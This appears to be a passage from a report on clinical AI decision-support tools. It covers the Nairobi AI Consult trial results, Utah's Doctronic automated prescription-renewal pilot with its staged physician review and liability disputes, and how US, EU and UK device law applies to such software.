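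The trial's designers planned for the tool to halve treatment failures from 2% to 1%, so the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. A 16% reduction would mean about three fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting that would take more than 80,000 patients, according to the usual sample-size formula and the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician. The real effect may be even smaller, since many errors never lead to a treatment failure.

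The trial could also have missed some benefits. A heart defect like the one Njeri found might cause no trouble within 14 days. The trial began four days after the first study ended and assigned the clinicians to groups again, so some in the control group had probably just spent weeks learning from AI Consult. Penda's standards were already high for the region, which left less room for improvement.

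As in the first study, physicians who reviewed the notes rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports this result in its headline and the lack of an effect on patients below it. The two findings can both be true, but the trial's main question was the effect on patients. The model cost about four cents per patient, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the long delays of the first study did not recur.

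The reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool. But only 31 of the patients analysed went to hospital or died, 14 with the tool and 17 without, which is far too few to rule out rare serious harm.

### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

Clinicians at Penda often ignored good advice. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those include all 232 cases in which clinicians ignored the advice, they followed it at least partly in the other 484, so following only some of it was apparently a common mistake.

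During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with a fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after AI Consult issued several red alerts, including one recommending oxygen. Red alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and Penda could not determine whether the clinician had seen them.

But the experts judged 42 of the 1,000 alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so a clinician who followed every red alert would sometimes harm a patient. The physicians' ratings from the 2025 study show that the colours were only a rough guide. The table includes visits in which the alerts were hidden.

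| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The physicians found more than half of the diagnoses that ended in red acceptable, and about a fifth of those that ended in green unacceptable. A clinician who treats the green tick as proof that nothing is wrong will miss many errors. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whichever colour appeared.

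Efforts to make clinicians use the tool can pressure them into following wrong advice. Penda's main measure counts a resolved red alert as a success even if the advice was wrong, and clinicians who see their personal score may follow alerts they disagree with to improve it. The law could add to the pressure. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who reject an AI's advice may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor confident in their own diagnosis might then follow a bad alert because doing so is easier to defend in court.

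Over a longer period, clinicians might lose skills that they no longer practise, but the 2025 study suggests that they can also learn from the tool. The share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and did not fall among the others. Those with the tool therefore seem to have learned to avoid some errors before it flagged them. They may also have learned to write notes that the model would not flag.

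Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on such tools for a long time could erode skills. They cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which reported that after clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was not randomised, so other changes could explain the fall, and the AI analysed images instead of writing advice, but the result is a reason to test for the same problem with language models. Neither Nairobi study tested for it, since both lasted less than three months and neither measured how users performed once the tool was taken away.

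### What a hospital can conclude

MAI-DxO's results are a good reason for a hospital to try such a system on its own cases. They can't be used to predict how many errors the hospital's doctors would avoid, because the simulated patient answers every question clearly and nobody has to act on the diagnosis. An advantage of the simulation is that the correct diagnosis is known. In a real clinic, the true diagnosis may never become certain, so the Nairobi researchers had to rely on physicians, who often disagreed.

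Based on the Nairobi studies, a tool like AI Consult can improve recorded decisions when managers work hard to get clinicians to use it, but similar clinics should not expect a large fall in treatment failures within two weeks. This evidence applies less directly to hospitals with specialists at hand or to models newer than GPT-4o.

McKinney and colleagues describe a sequence of tests on past data, then silent deployment, then a randomised comparison with ordinary care. A hospital can follow this sequence by first running the tool with its alerts hidden, as Penda did for half its clinicians. The hospital would learn how often its staff make the errors the tool is supposed to catch, which largely determines the absolute benefit. It would also learn how many alerts its own experts consider correct. If the hospital then introduces the tool in stages, it can choose at random which clinicians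 get the tool first and compare the groups at little extra cost.

The comparison should include the length of visits and an outcome common enough to measure with the hospital's number of patients. The hospital should also count how often clinicians follow or reject alerts, separately for good and bad advice, because a single compliance rate doesn't show whether they evaluate the advice or just follow it. To check for loss of skill, it could hide the alerts again for short periods and see whether regular users make more errors than they did before they had the tool.

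## Utah's automated prescription renewals and medical device law

In Nairobi, a clinician could always reject the model's advice. Utah has agreed to let software make a medical decision without a clinician approving it first, starting with the renewal of existing prescriptions. The state announced the pilot with the company Doctronic on 6 January 2026. Seven months later, a physician was still checking every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the published results are weak evidence of what would happen without a doctor's supervision.

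### What the agreement allows

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office) in 2024. According to the AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can relax a rule for one AI product for a limited time, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), published by the AI office, sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

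A patient who needs more blood pressure tablets creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of what pharmacies have dispensed. The patient then says what the drug is for and whether it is working, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the software sends the pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI system. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

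The software must pass a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, if the information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests the drug is causing problems. A case also goes to a physician if a newer prescription has a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

The original list had 192 drugs, including common tablets for blood pressure and diabetes, antidepressants, contraceptives and inhalers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists the exclusions as controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is loose, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The memorandum notes that kidney tests matter for patients on metformin, and doctors normally check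 levothyroxine doses with blood tests.

Doctronic must report to the state every month on how many requests the software accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". These reports could miss some harm, because a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell Doctronic.

### The staged design and the rule of three

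The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases. For the first 250 patients, they review every decision before anything goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare errors. If a share *p* of all renewals contains a serious error, and errors occur independently, the chance of finding none in 250 is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so a much higher rate is hard to reconcile with finding no errors. For any large sample, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives almost the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

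| Review completed without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors in 50,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 renewals (phase one) | 1.2% | 600 |
| 1,250 renewals (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 120 |
| 30,000 renewals | 0.01% | 5 |

These are upper limits, and the real number could be far lower. But the volume in the table is realistic, because the company expected tens of thousands of Utah patients to use the service in its first year, according to Fortune (2026).

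The 1.2% limit is also somewhat too low. The agreement counts patients, including those whose requests the software refused. If each of the 250 patients made one request and the software approved 72% of them, as in the early results, physicians would have reviewed only 180 approvals, and the limit would be 1.7%. Patients who renew several drugs add to the number of approvals, but their renewals aren't independent of one another. If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true rate of 2.4%.

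In phase one, a physician can stop a wrong renewal. In phase two, the review comes afterwards, when the patient may already have taken the tablets. By phase three, most errors will escape review because only a sample of renewals is checked. At 5,000 renewals a month and one serious error per 1,000, there would be about five serious errors a month. A 5% sample would have roughly a 22% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample would have a 39% chance. Sampling can reveal a large decline in quality, but it is a poor way to find rare, dangerous mistakes.

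### The first five months

Utah published results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referred cases did not need a physician.

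At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, of which physicians would accept 655 and question 65. The remaining 280 would go to a physician, 87 of them unnecessarily. The AI office welcomed the caution. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The earlier agreement rate would then no longer describe the product, because the added approvals would come from the cases where the software's confidence had been lowest.

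A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This method can raise the score but not lower it, because the second physician did not review the 91% of renewals that the first had accepted. A second review might have turned up objections there too. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, instead states that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fairer comparison, but two doctors who rely on the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong.

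The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the software had gathered, so they could spot a bad decision more easily than a question the software had failed to ask. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, objected in a letter to the board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It wants independent studies that also count missed problems and wrongly refused renewals.

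About three months into the pilot, the state had received no report of a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and physicians as minor to moderate risk at most. An outside team had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse by users, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The lack of reported incidents is encouraging, but it can't be credited to the software alone while a physician approves every order.

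### Changes since the launch

In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding checks for three drugs that prevent clots: apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. Patients would answer the software's questions about bruising, blood in the urine and planned operations, and any worrying answer would go to a physician. They would also need to see a physician after about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, which makes the body lose water and salts, the office wanted a recent blood test on file.

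The state's slides confirm that one drug was removed from the list and that the process for certain others is clearer. The original list also contains ticagrelor, another anti-clotting drug, and furosemide, which, like chlorthalidone, can disturb the body's salts. The memorandum sets no special checks for either drug.

Much of the memorandum deals with information the software lacks. A pharmacy record shows that a patient collected a drug, but not that a hospital doctor stopped it last week because of failing kidneys. The office considered requiring patients to either share their health record or attend a free video appointment before a renewal. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to do one of these and record the reasons if they refuse. A requirement would have excluded some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

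Utah has approved more pilots. By October there were four, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Nolla's software can write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). With a first prescription, unlike a renewal, no clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so Doctronic's agreement rates are little guide to Nolla's safety.

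### Who is liable for a wrong renewal

The agreement protects Doctronic from state action for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the terms. It also bars professional discipline of a physician who is only the named prescriber on an automated renewal and never dealt with the patient. Neither protection stops an injured patient from suing. Doctronic must also cover the state's costs if someone makes a claim against the state over the pilot.

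A patient's right to sue is less useful if it is unclear who owed them a duty of care. Normally the prescribing doctor is responsible for a mistake. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not decided whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility, mostly because the question had not come before them. A patient might argue that the software fell below the standard of a competent physician, or that it was a defective product. The two arguments require different evidence, and a company could try to defeat the first by denying that it practises medicine.

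Doctronic's own terms of service did roughly that. The version the AI office reviewed stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor-patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed that none of this apply to renewals under the pilot, and the state's slides list new terms on liability among the improvements. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers the AI, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). Such insurance helps a patient only after the company accepts fault or a court finds it at fault.

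### Lapsed prescriptions and missed check-ups

One argument for the pilot is that some people run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment. In its proposal, Doctronic noted that all but five of Utah's counties had too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while an automated renewal could take minutes. Automated renewals would also save physicians time, although the pilot has not yet measured how much.

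Supporters often cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. The pilot could prevent few of those deaths. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, and he included people who can't afford the drug in that share. Faster renewal doesn't help them or people who stop taking tablets because of side effects.

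The AI office makes a stronger argument by comparing the pilot with ordinary practice. Doctors' offices often approve renewals in batches with little review, and a Utah pharmacist can already supply an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. Requiring full records from Doctronic would hold it to a standard that many human prescribers don't meet. But the office concedes that a pharmacist may know the customer, and that an up-to-date record matters most in long-term illness.

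The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. Its members argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which the doctor considers side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that review, a patient may stay on the wrong treatment for years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also disputed that renewal is a low-risk administrative task.

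The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that physicians were reviewing every decision. This was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't answer the objection to phases two and three, when physicians no longer approve renewals in advance. Officials have since set up a working group with the board.

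Critics also thought the state had asked for too little evidence beforehand. Doctronic's main study covered 500 urgent-care consultations, and its treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them. Deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug is a different task from treating a new sore throat. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, found that Utah had planned no independent evaluation. The state has since started one.

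Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, which promotes state laws to license medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' fear of losing income, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctors and Doctronic both have a financial interest in the outcome. But the AI office proposed changes in response to the board members' warnings about flecainide and clot-preventing drugs, so at least some of the objections had medical substance.

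### When US law treats software as a device

Utah can relax its own licensing rules but not federal law, and the agreement leaves Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices and requires many of them to pass a review before sale.

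The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinical decisions from medical device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines, must make recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional review the reasons independently instead of relying mainly on the software. A program that suggests antibiotics to a doctor and shows the relevant guideline could qualify, but it wouldn't if it gave the same advice directly to a patient.

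The FDA relaxed its reading of this exemption in January 2026. Its earlier guidance had favoured software that offered a choice of options. Under the new guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The doctor must be able to check the reasons for the recommendation, but the exemption does not require the doctor to check them. This can matter to patients, because reviewers in the studies of AI-drafted notes and messages missed many planted errors.

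A second guidance document from the same month covers low-risk wellness products, such as apps that encourage sleep or exercise. The FDA now includes some wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood sugar, if they don't use invasive sensors and their makers sell them for wellness rather than for managing a disease. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it says ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment. Such a disclaimer helps a company but doesn't settle whether its product is a medical device, because the FDA can also consider the product's design and marketing.

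Doctronic doesn't easily qualify for an exemption under either document. Its software makes treatment decisions, and after phase one no health professional would review them before they took effect. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, concludes that this use meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. This argument has some force because states do decide who may prescribe, but that power doesn't by itself exempt a product from federal device law. A bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with state approval, which suggests that its sponsors thought current law unclear or unfavourable.

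The FDA has not settled whether medical device law covers Doctronic's prescription renewals. It told The Philadelphia Inquirer in July that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought authorisation. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, so the first clear answer may come from a court after a patient is injured.

### One approval for a model with many uses

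Device review works best when a product does one thing. A company that sells software for spotting lung tumours can measure how many it misses on scans with known diagnoses, then seek approval of that version for that use. A generative model can interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and counsel a patient, and no finite set of test cases covers everything users might ask it. Bressman argues that such a model resembles a practitioner more than a device.

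Frequent updates add to the problem. The FDA can approve some changes in advance if the maker describes them and how it will test each one. This suits scan-reading software that the maker retrains on new scans. It is harder to use when another company supplies the underlying model and replaces it with one whose errors nobody can predict. Utah's agreement has the same weakness. Doctronic's proposal promises regular updates, but the phases are based on the number of patients. Because the agreement doesn't restart the count after a major software change, a thousand clean reviews of one version could justify less supervision of the next.

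Medical device law fits a narrow product better than an open-ended chatbot. Doctronic's renewal service has a fixed drug list, set topics to cover and a limited choice of actions. A regulator could test each new version on the same difficult cases, including patients whose kidneys are failing or who have just left hospital. It could then approve the service without approving everything the model can do.

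Bressman prefers to license medical AI much as doctors are licensed, with common entry standards and continued monitoring. Utah's slides include a similar idea, with FDA evaluation followed by a "digital residency" under state supervision. A licence would suit the range of tasks better than device approval. It would still have to deal with updates, because a model can change more from one month to the next than a doctor does, and a mistake in one model can reach every patient who uses it.

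### The European Union and the United Kingdom

An experiment like Utah's would be harder to run under EU law. Member states decide who may prescribe, but the Medical Device Regulation applies directly in all of them and allows only narrow exemptions. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into at least class IIa, which requires assessment by an independent body. It moves to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Doctronic's software would very probably need this assessment before any patient could use it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed easing the device rules, including those for classifying software.

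The EU's AI Act adds duties, including on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, for AI in medical devices that need independent assessment. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as the triage of emergency patients, the date is now 2 December 2027. The medical device rules already apply, and the delay does not suspend them. The Act also places separate obligations on companies that supply general-purpose models, so the firm that builds the medical product is not solely responsible.

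EU countries must apply a new product liability directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so a patient injured by defective renewal software could claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. The patient would still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, though courts can presume these in some technically complex cases.

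Great Britain's device rules date from 2002 and follow older EU law. They put much medical software in the lowest class, where makers declare their own compliance. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move more of it into classes that require outside assessment. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

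Britain's MHRA, which enforces device law, runs a testing scheme called the AI Airlock, in which companies work with the agency on the problems of regulating new AI devices. In Utah, the state's AI office supervises the pilot, and the federal device regulator is not involved. Britain also limits prescribing to doctors and other qualified professionals. An automated service there could prepare a renewal for one of them to approve, as in Utah's phase one, but Parliament or ministers would have to change the law before it could renew prescriptions without that approval.
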